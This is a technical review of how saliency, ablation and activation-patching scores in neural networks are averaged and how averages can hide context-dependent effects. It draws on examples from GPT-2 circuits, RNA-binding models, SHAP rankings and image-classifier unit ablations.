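# Averaging in saliency and ablation analyses of neural networks, and the detection of context-dependent contributions

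## How saliency and ablation scores are averaged, and what an average can hide

A neural network turns an input (a sentence, an image, a stretch of DNA) into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers want to know which parts of the input and of the network a given output depends on. Saliency methods give each input element an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Ablation methods remove or replace an input element or a component inside the network and measure how the output changes. The two literatures developed mostly separately, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that they share techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

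Each score describes one element in one input, but researchers want to make broader claims, such as that a component copies names or that a motif (a short recurring DNA sequence, typically one that a regulatory protein binds) switches a gene on. So they average scores over many occurrences of a pattern, where an occurrence is one appearance at one place in one input. This works well if the pattern has much the same effect everywhere. If its contribution depends on context, meaning its position, its neighbours and the rest of the input, the average may not describe any single occurrence. Some researchers hold that the average is still the right thing to explain. Others split it by position or context, or measure interactions directly, and some suspect that much of the variation is noise.

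### Saliency maps

The simplest attribution score multiplies each input element by the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes as that element changes:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

A saliency map shows each element's score at its position in the input. In a linear model, the product of gradient and input is the coefficient times the value. In a network, this product can be a badly misleading score where the output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero there, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output by 1.

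Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (a black image, for instance) to the actual input:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example above, x now gets a score of 1.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, when a function returns the minimum of two inputs and they change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to the first input. The Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, credits half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Shrikumar, Greenside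 and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it misleading to credit only one input, since both matter to a minimum. Their method, DeepLIFT, can avoid this by tracking positive and negative contributions separately. Axioms do not quite settle the choice either, because the proofs that single out integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

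### Ablation and activation patching

Write a for the activation of a component (or the value of an input element) and r for its replacement. The ablation effect on input x is

$$e(x) = F(x) - F(x;\ a \leftarrow r)$$

so a positive effect means that the component was raising the output. Zero ablation sets r = 0. Mean ablation sets r to the component's average activation over some reference dataset, and resample ablation takes r from a run on another input. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a component's usual activation as a constant offset. Mean ablation leaves that constant in place and removes only what varies from input to input.

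Activation patching is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen second input, the counterfactual prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a component n as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{noise}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where M is the model and L the measure of behaviour. This is patched minus clean, the reverse of the sign convention above. One can also patch in the other direction. In the procedure of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the first run is on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the second is on a corrupted one that names the Colosseum instead. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If "Paris" comes back, the component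 carries something that matters.

Their preferred measure is the logit difference (LD). A logit is the raw score a language model gives to a candidate next token (a word or piece of a word) before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Normalised, the patching effect is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

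with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery. It remains the standard measure, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

Patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching applies gradient times input inside the network, approximating all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient at that component.

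### Circuits, faithfulness and the indirect object task

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied one, in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

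Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The names come in two orders: ABBA, as in the example (Mary, John, John, then the answer Mary), and BABA, with the first two swapped. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. For ablations, they used a parallel dataset with three unrelated names in the same templates, so the grammar is the same but no name repeats.

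The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, others then steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Another group, the negative name movers, makes the correct answer less likely.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the attention heads outside it and left the model's other components alone. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains after such an ablation. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original value.

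That 87% is a ratio of two averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, and got substantially higher figures. For example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%, while the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. Both calculations are valid, but the second gives a prompt with a small logit difference the same weight as one with a large difference. On the real task, Miller and colleagues found single prompts with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore fails to match the model on many individual prompts, even though it matches on average.

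### Where averaging enters

The most obvious average is over examples, as when Zhang and Nanda average their IOI patching effects over 500 prompts. But a published score has usually been averaged in several other ways first.

One is over positions within an input. Automatic methods for finding circuits commonly add up a connection's scores at all token positions and then make a single decision to keep or drop it. (A sum and a mean rank connections identically when all inputs have the same length. When lengths differ they need not.)

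Scores can also be averaged over occurrences of a pattern, and the number of copies in each input can then matter. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences with up to three inserted copies of each of two motifs. When a sequence had several copies of one motif, DeepLIFT spread the credit for the motif's presence across them. An average over all occurrences therefore combines copies that received all the credit with copies that received only part of it. The average would fall if more sequences in the dataset had several copies, even if the network stayed the same.

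Averaging is easier to miss in the choice of replacement values. Mean ablation averages the activations first and runs the model once, whereas resampling runs the model on many real activations and averages the results. The two agree if the rest of the network is linear. Suppose an activation is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later layer squares it. Every real value gives 1, but the mean activation, 0, which the component never takes, gives 0. Mean ablation therefore yields an effect of 1 and resampling an effect of 0. The same choice arises with saliency baselines. Shrikumar and colleagues averaged some of their DNA scores over several shuffled versions of each sequence, using each shuffle as a reference.

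Researchers sometimes restrict an average on purpose. In the IOI experiments, a given token position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another, so Wang and colleagues computed each component's mean only over sentences from the same template. Averaging across templates would have blurred grammatical information they wanted to keep.

### Three ways to summarise a set of scores

Given scores $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for one pattern or component, the usual summaries are the signed mean, the mean absolute value and the maximum absolute value:

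$$\frac{1}{n}\sum e_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_j|, \qquad \max_j |e_j|$$

The signed mean keeps direction. It also keeps completeness: if the scores in each input add up to the change in output, their signed means add up to the average change. What it loses is everything that cancels. Cancellation is the loss that occurs when positive and negative effects go into the same sum, and Kramár and colleagues measure it with the ratio

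$$1 - \frac{|\sum e_j|}{\sum |e_j|}$$

which is 0 when all effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. It does occur in language models: in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, signed summing over positions removed 7–13% of the total absolute attribution.

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, and Kramár and colleagues do so for that reason. However, it discards the direction of the effect. A component that always adds 2 gets the same score as one that adds 2 half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. Noise also no longer averages out to zero. If a component has no effect but its measured scores are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value settles near 0.8σ, even with more data.

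The maximum captures rare, strong effects but doesn't show how rare they are. A single outlier can determine it, and it tends to increase with the number of scores.

Other rules fall between these. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count characters, weights each patching score by its own absolute value, so that many near-zero scores do not dilute a few strong ones. Instead of averaging, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extract a circuit for each example and keep the components that appear in at least a set share of examples. Whole heads and layers easily meet this threshold, but most individual neurons do not.

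Three small examples show what the summaries do.

In the first example, a pattern adds 2 to the output when a partner is present and subtracts 2 when it is absent, and the two contexts are equally common. The signed mean is 0, as it would be for a pattern the model ignores. The mean absolute value is 2. Recovering the actual behaviour requires the conditional effects, which are the averages within each kind of context: +2 with the partner and −2 without it. The signed mean also depends on how often the partner is present in the data. If it were present 75% of the time, the signed mean would be +1.

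In the second case, a pattern adds 3 at one position in ten and nothing at the other nine, so its mean is 0.3. A pattern that adds 0.5 at every position will rank higher. Taking absolute values does not change this, because no contributions have cancelled. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) treats this dilution as a separate fault from cancellation. Cancellation makes a search miss connections that matter, while dilution makes it favour connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one.

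The third problem is the hardest to fix. Suppose a model outputs 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. Ablating A then changes the output from 1 to 0 when B is absent, but has no effect when B is present. If B is present in 80% of the inputs that contain A, the average effect of ablating A is 0.2. It would be 0.5 if B were present in half of them, and 0.01 if B were present in 99%. The function is the same in all three cases, so the average depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

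| | Sign flips with partner | One position in ten | A or B, with B in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Maximum absolute value | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean weighted by absolute value | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cancellation ratio | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional effects | +2 and −2 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

No summary in the table does well on all three examples, and the cancellation ratio flags only the first.

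Shrikumar and colleagues begin with an either-or network, in which removing either of two inputs leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is also zero. Integrated gradients handles this case better. If the network computes A + B capped at 1 and the baseline is zero for both, each input scores 0.5 when both are present, and A scores 1 when it is alone. Averaged over the same 80/20 dataset, A scores 0.6, compared with 0.2 under ablation. The direction of patching also matters. Restoring A to a run that has neither input raises the output from 0 to 1, although removing A from a run that has both changes nothing. Real networks also contain such arrangements. For example, the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small copy names strongly only when the regular name-mover heads are disabled.

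### The interaction contrast

An interaction between two things, A and B, is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Measuring it takes four runs: with both present, with only A, with only B, and with neither.

$$f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

For the either-or example, the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It equals the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent, here 0 − 1. The negative sign indicates redundancy, because the two together do less than the sum of what each does alone. In the first example, the contrast is 2 − (−2) = +4. Neither value depends on how often the two patterns occur together in the data, which is the contrast's main advantage over an average effect.

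It has drawbacks. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and hence 10,296 pairs of them, and a three-way interaction needs eight runs instead of four. Some runs may also put the model in states that never arose in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this worry about Shapley values, which rely on similar mixtures of input and baseline. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that information can also bypass the patch in a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most current language models, because every component has a path around it.

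The contrast also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model starts with a logit of 0, which is a probability of 0.5, and each of two patterns adds 2 to the logit. On the logit scale the contrast is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, the same four runs give 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5, or about −0.28. The second pattern seems to do less only because the first has already brought the probability close to its maximum of 1. This is one good reason to measure effects in logits, and to be cautious when two papers disagree about an interaction but used different output measures.

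### Splitting the variance

With many occurrences and a proposed way of sorting them into contexts, one can ask how much of the variation in effects the sorting accounts for. For an effect e and a context C, the total variance divides exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[e \mid C]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(e \mid C)\big]$$

The first part is the variance between contexts, which is the spread of the conditional effects around the overall mean. The second is the average variance within a context. In the example where the sign flips with the partner, the total variance is 4, and all of it is between contexts when cases are sorted by whether the partner is present. In the either-or example, the total variance is 0.16, and all of it is between contexts when cases are sorted by B.

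The split between within-context and between-context variance depends on how the contexts are sorted. For the pattern that acts at one position in ten, the total variance is 0.81. Sorting by exact position puts all of it between contexts. Sorting into the first five positions and the last five, with the active position among the first five, gives conditional effects of 0.6 and 0, a between-context variance of 0.09, and a within-context variance of 0.72. A researcher who tried only this coarse split might conclude that position hardly matters. Variance within contexts can therefore come from measurement noise or from dependence on something nobody has sorted by yet.

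Noise also adds to the variance between contexts, because researchers can only estimate each conditional effect by averaging over the occurrences in that context, and these averages vary by chance. With ten occurrences per context and a within-context variance of 1, the estimates will have a variance of about 0.1 even if the pattern has the same effect in every context.

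## The case for averages as the target of explanation

A single input cannot confirm a general claim about what a component or motif does, and explanations of single inputs vary widely. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Global importance analysis* that attribution maps of individual DNA and RNA sequences are often noisy. A score in one map may mean little outside that sequence, so it is hard to see what holds across a dataset.

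Averaging reduces noise. If scores vary between inputs with standard deviation σ, an average over n independent inputs has a typical error of σ/√n. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With that much variation, a score from one prompt typically differs from the mean by about 50%, and an average over 100 prompts by about 5%.

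Looking at many inputs is useful even without noise. For any single output, the direction that mattered in a layer's activation space is trivially the direction of the input's activation vector. Only a comparison across inputs shows which directions the network uses repeatedly.

### The expected effect over a population

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanations as statistics of functions, much as a mean or a correlation is a statistic of a dataset. On this view, researchers should first decide what quantity they want to estimate. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues write it down explicitly. If S(e, x, x′) is the effect of patching component e on input x with its activation from the counterfactual prompt x′ (patched minus clean, as before), the target is its expected value over a distribution D of inputs and counterfactuals:

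$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x') \sim D}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

Nobody can run every pair in D, so researchers estimate μ with the mean over a finite dataset and keep the components whose estimates are large enough.

In the either-or example, the average effect of A was 0.2 or 0.5 depending on how often B was also present. Because D is part of the definition, defenders of averaging can accept both numbers as correct answers about two different populations. The average benefit in a vaccine trial likewise depends on how many participants are already immune. Researchers can still report that average, but they should also say who the participants were.

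Méloux and colleagues have some reservations about the target they formalise. They conclude that a component's importance is a random variable that depends on the input and the counterfactual, rather than a fixed property of the component. They want researchers to report how stable their circuits are.

### Global importance analysis

Koo and colleagues developed the clearest example of a method that aims at a population average from the start. Their network, ResidualBind, reads a short RNA sequence (up to 41 letters, each A, C, G or U) and predicts how strongly a particular protein binds to it. To measure the effect of a pattern φ placed at position i, they proceed as follows:

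1. Sample N background sequences. They used 1,000.
2. Make a copy of each one and overwrite the letters starting at position i with φ.
3. Run the network on both versions and subtract the prediction without the pattern from the prediction with it.
4. Average the differences.

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(f(x_n^{\phi_i}) - f(x_n)\Big)$$

They call each difference a local effect and the average the global importance of the pattern.

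Simply comparing the network's average predictions for real sequences with and without the pattern can misstate the pattern's effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose the network adds 1 to its prediction for a motif and 2 for an end rich in G and C. If 80% of the sequences with the motif have such an end, compared with 30% of the others, the difference between the averages is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, double the motif's actual effect. Inserting the motif into a fixed set of backgrounds, away from that end, raises the average prediction by 1.

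Koo and colleagues compare global importance analysis to a randomised controlled trial, because whether a sequence receives the pattern has nothing to do with what else it contains, so other features cannot explain the difference. It has one advantage over a trial, in which each patient is either treated or untreated. A researcher can run the network on every sequence both with and without the pattern, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of background sequences. However, the method measures the pattern's effect on the network's prediction, so if the network has learned something false about binding, the result will include that error.

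### What the choice of background assumes

The relevance of an average depends on the sequences it is taken over. Koo and colleagues tried seven kinds of background sequence. One came from a "profile" model, which draws each letter independently according to how often it occurs at that position in the data. This keeps positional bias but destroys motifs. Two were real sequences shuffled either letter by letter or in a way that preserves the counts of adjacent letter pairs. The other four were unaltered real sequences, one set from each quartile of measured binding strength.

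Each choice of background involves a trade-off. Random backgrounds remove the sequence features that usually accompany a motif, so if motifs in real sequences interact with each other or with the way the RNA folds, the average describes a population of sequences that exists only in the computer. Real backgrounds preserve those features, but they may contain other copies of the motif or some feature that systematically alters its effect.

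Koo and colleagues got consistent results with all seven, although they note that their dataset made this easy. Its designers made the sequences diverse, with every possible nine-letter string appearing at least 16 times, so random sequences resemble them fairly well. The authors recommend checking several backgrounds on other data.

Later users have averaged over quite different sets of sequences. *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* uses 5,000 sequences in which all four letters are equally likely. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a tool for predicting where proteins bind plant DNA, uses 1,000 real sequences from the negative class and also averages over five insertion points. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* inserts pairs of motifs into background regions specific to each cell type, and averages over 100 sequences and five trained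 copies of the model. A motif's "global importance" is therefore not directly comparable between these papers. Other variants report a separate average for each insertion position, as *Modeling chromatin state from sequence across angiosperms using recurrent convolutional neural networks* does for 530 plant motifs.

Subtracting one prediction from another to measure an effect is also a choice. *Discovering differential genome sequence activity with interpretable and efficient deep learning* reports that a ratio of predictions gives more accurate estimates of motif effects than a difference when the training data contain many more binding sites for one protein than for another.

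### Results on RNA-binding proteins

Across 244 experiments, ResidualBind's binding predictions had an average correlation of 0.69 with the measurements, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier neural network and 0.46 for a method based on counting short strings. Koo and colleagues wanted to know what ResidualBind had learned that the earlier models had not.

They began with RBFOX1, a protein known to bind the motif UGCAUG. When they inserted every possible six-letter string into the middle of the background sequences, UGCAUG had the highest global importance. They then changed the motif one letter at a time. The resulting drops in global importance correlated significantly with laboratory measurements of how much each change weakens binding (p = 0.0015), so in this case the average tracked a real property of the protein.

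Next, they inserted one, two and three copies of the motif. The effects added up, except that two copies placed very close together had less effect, as one would expect if two proteins obstructed each other. The effects of a weaker motif with two letters changed also added up. Most of the other proteins showed the same pattern when the copies did not overlap. An average works best in this situation because, if a motif adds about the same amount wherever it occurs, the mean describes individual sequences as well as the population.

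The protein VTS1, by contrast, binds its motif in a hairpin, a stretch of RNA that folds back and pairs with itself to form a stem with an unpaired loop at the end. ResidualBind received only the RNA sequence, with no information about folding. Koo and colleagues designed backgrounds that would form a hairpin and placed the motif either in the loop or in the stem. ResidualBind predicted higher binding when the motif was in the loop. Averaging separately over these two narrower populations revealed a difference that a single average over random backgrounds would have hidden.

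They also found that G and C letters near the 3′ end of the sequence raised the predictions in nearly all experiments, though the amount varied by protein. They don't know why, but suspect it may come from the laboratory protocol. If so, the method has revealed an artefact that the network uses, which might partly explain why such networks gain less on data from living cells.

### Averaging scores that were made for single inputs

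Koo and colleagues designed their experiment to measure a particular average. More often, researchers take attribution scores meant for individual inputs and average them afterwards. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) criticise this practice in *Summarize with Caution*. They focus on SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to divide the credit for one prediction among the features (the columns of a data table). SHAP's standard software also ranks features by their mean absolute score over the training set.

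One model, trained on the Adult dataset from the 1994 US census, predicted whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. A few large scores had raised the mean for capital gain above that of a feature that was important for more people. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range of its scores, because of some extreme values in the data.

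Their other model used data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range of scores. When Okeson and colleagues measured only the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, white cell count still ranked highly but red cell count did not. The importance of red cell count may therefore come from a few patients.

These are good reasons to distrust a ranking by mean absolute value, but weaker reasons to distrust averaging itself. The share of people for whom a feature is in the top three is also a population average, of a yes-or-no variable. It measures how many people the feature affects rather than how much the feature moves predictions in total, and neither measure is right for every purpose.

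Another problem is that the usual version of SHAP calculates a feature's score by mixing values from different rows of the data, so it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur together. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function on data that lie on a ring. They chose the function's values off the ring so that one feature's SHAP score was exactly zero at every data point, even though the function varied with that feature on the ring. Because every score is zero, averaging the absolute values also gives zero.

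Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that shuffling each column of the data independently fixes this. If one then calculates and averages the absolute SHAP scores on the shuffled rows, a small average does mean that dropping the feature will have little effect. Koo and colleagues' profile model does much the same to RNA, since it draws each position independently. But the guarantee covers mean absolute SHAP scores, and the signed average in global importance analysis can still be zero when positive and negative effects cancel.

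Okeson and colleagues also studied how people use these rankings. All ten machine learning developers in their preliminary interviews relied on the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work, although they knew it had flaws. Seven of them returned for the main study. Each first saw a notebook with the standard ranking, and then one that also ranked features by range, by range without outliers, and by how often each feature was in the top three.

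Five of the seven participants looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, to learn about the model or to start debugging it. One developer noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and probably reflects missing or mistyped data. Participants also became less sure of their earlier statements about the model. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in practice.

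Okeson and colleagues count the lower confidence as a success. That seems plausible, but the study did not test whether participants' beliefs about the models became more accurate. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice.

### The dispute over single units in image classifiers

An earlier dispute shows how an average can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the number itself is correct. Many units in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image. (A unit here is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, one filter together with its activations across the image.) Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether these selective units matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

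$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_−max is its mean activation over all other classes. Then they ablated units one at a time and recorded the change in the network's overall loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks may not need selective units to perform well, which cast doubt on a good deal of research that studied such units.

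Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

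Overall accuracy barely changed because, with equally many test images in each class, it is the mean of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class therefore lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Some classes also improved slightly, which offset part of the loss.

Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in activation space, each a mixture of many units, and found smaller worst-case losses than when they removed single units. This control helps answer the objection that the worst of 365 changes will look bad by chance alone. Selectivity predicted a unit's largest loss in any one class quite well but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, did not predict the overall loss. Both sets of measurements could therefore be right.

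Later experiments support the class-level picture. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) chose the 20 of 512 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. When they removed these units, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they repeated this for each of the 365 classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell to 53.0% on average. They chose the units using training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so chance is not a likely explanation for these drops.

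Removing a unit can even have opposite effects on overall accuracy and on accuracy for a single class. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that removing one unit from a small digit classifier lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, replied that single-unit ablation is a poor guide because several units may carry the same information, so removing one changes little. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. This raised test accuracy by over 2% in one network, and in another it reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. More recently, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found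 that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

The finding that networks can do without selective units is important, but it is consistent with the work of Zhou and colleagues, who asked what an already trained network relies on. Redundancy doesn't undermine their finding either, because it makes ablation effects look smaller than they should and cannot easily explain a loss of 50 points. It was a mistake to infer from a small average effect that selective units are unimportant to what the network does.

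### Reporting the spread beside the mean

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, calls this mistake a mismatch between the estimand (the quantity that a study measures) and the claim. The paper recommends that researchers state which inputs they are explaining, how far their claim extends and how uncertain it is. Defenders of averaging can accept every example above on these terms. Overall accuracy is the right measure for deciding whether to delete a unit from a classifier that will see all 365 kinds of place equally often, but the wrong one for finding out what the unit does.

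The other half of the defence is to report how much the effects vary. This requires the standard deviation of the effects as well as the standard error of their mean, which shrinks as the dataset grows. For example, the pattern that adds 2 with a partner and subtracts 2 without it has a mean effect close to 0 over 400 inputs, with a standard error of 0.1. The standard deviation of 2 shows that the pattern affects individual inputs, whereas the mean and standard error alone would look like convincing evidence that it does nothing. Reporting the standard deviation would also have helped with the bed unit. If youth hostels and bedrooms were the only classes affected, the mean loss would be 0.1 points and the standard deviation across classes 1.4 points, about 14 times as large.

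Koo and colleagues follow this practice with box plots that show the distribution of local effects and mark the global importance on it. But publishing the spread does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Okeson and colleagues' first notebook included plots of every feature's full distribution of scores, and participants still based their descriptions of the model on the top few features in the ranking.

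Even when a large spread comes from context, the standard deviation doesn't show which context. Koo and colleagues could separate loops from stems because biologists already knew that VTS1 binds hairpins. Without such knowledge, researchers have to try different ways of dividing the population.

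## The case for scoring each position separately

Position is the easiest property to sort scores by, because every token has one and researchers can identify it without a theory of the model. It can also matter a great deal. When a model adds two three-digit numbers, for example, it has to carry from the ones to the tens and from the tens to the hundreds, so the connection involved runs only between neighbouring digits. Haklay and colleagues argue that automatic searches for circuits describe such connections badly, because they keep or drop each edge (a connection that passes one component's output to another) at all positions at once.

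Researchers who work out circuits by hand usually treat positions separately. Wang and colleagues identified five kinds of token that matter in an IOI prompt, including the second mention of the repeated name and the last token. But this work is slow and can be biased. Researchers also tend to infer connections from which positions a head attends to, and strong attention doesn't prove an effect on the output. Haklay and colleagues therefore wanted an automatic method that distinguishes positions in the same way.

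### Missed edges and overrated edges

Haklay and colleagues illustrate two errors with invented scores for three edges at two positions. In the first example, one edge scores 100 and −100, another 1 and 3, and the third −10 and 12. Summing across positions gives 0, 4 and 2, so the edge with by far the largest effects ranks last because its scores cancel.

In the second illustration, the first edge has scores of 2 and 0, the second 1.5 and 1.5, and the third 1 and 1.5, so the sums are 2, 3 and 2.5. The edge with the largest single effect again ranks last, although no scores cancel. This is the dilution described earlier, which Haklay and colleagues call overestimation.

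To see how often this happens in a real model, they scored the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI and ranked them by three rules. Write s for an edge's score at position p in example x:

$$A = \sum_x \sum_p |s_{x,p}|, \qquad B = \sum_x \Big|\sum_p s_{x,p}\Big|, \qquad C = \sum_x \max_p |s_{x,p}|$$

Rules A and B differ only in whether opposite signs at different positions can offset each other, so comparing them measures cancellation. Comparing A with C measures overestimation, because C does not account for how many positions an edge acts at. As a control, Haklay and colleagues applied the same rule to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting rankings.

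| Edges compared | A against B (cancellation) | Control | A against C (overestimation) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each percentage is the share of one list that is missing from the other, so changing the rule replaces about one in six of the top 1% of edges. The order also changes. The rank correlation is 0.76 for cancellation and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with about 0.98 in the controls, which makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation. The decline from 17% to 12% in longer lists is less informative than it seems, because any two lists must overlap completely once they include every edge.

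The choice of rule matters in these examples, but which rule is right depends on what a circuit may contain. An edge's signed sum over positions estimates the effect of patching the edge at all positions at once, so it is a sensible score if a circuit has to keep or drop each edge everywhere. Dropping the edge with 100 and −100 would change little overall, and keeping the edge with 1.5 at both positions preserves more than keeping the one with 2 and 0. Ranking edges by signed sum is a mistake when a circuit can keep an edge at one position and drop it at another, or when researchers read the ranking as a list of the edges that contribute to the model's behaviour. The better test is therefore whether circuits that can include an edge at only some positions reproduce the model's behaviour with fewer edges.

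### Edges between positions

The scores come from edge attribution patching, a method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). It extends attribution patching to edges, and its score for the edge from component u to component v is

$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of u on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the measure M (on IOI, the logit difference) with respect to the input of v. A negative score means that patching the edge would lower the logit difference, so the edge was helping.

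*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* groups these scores on IOI by the role of the head where each edge starts. As expected, edges from name movers have mostly negative scores, and edges from negative name movers have mostly positive ones. But the scores are spread around zero for edges from heads that detect the repeated name or steer attention away from it. Some of those edges may have little effect, while others may help at one position and hurt at another.

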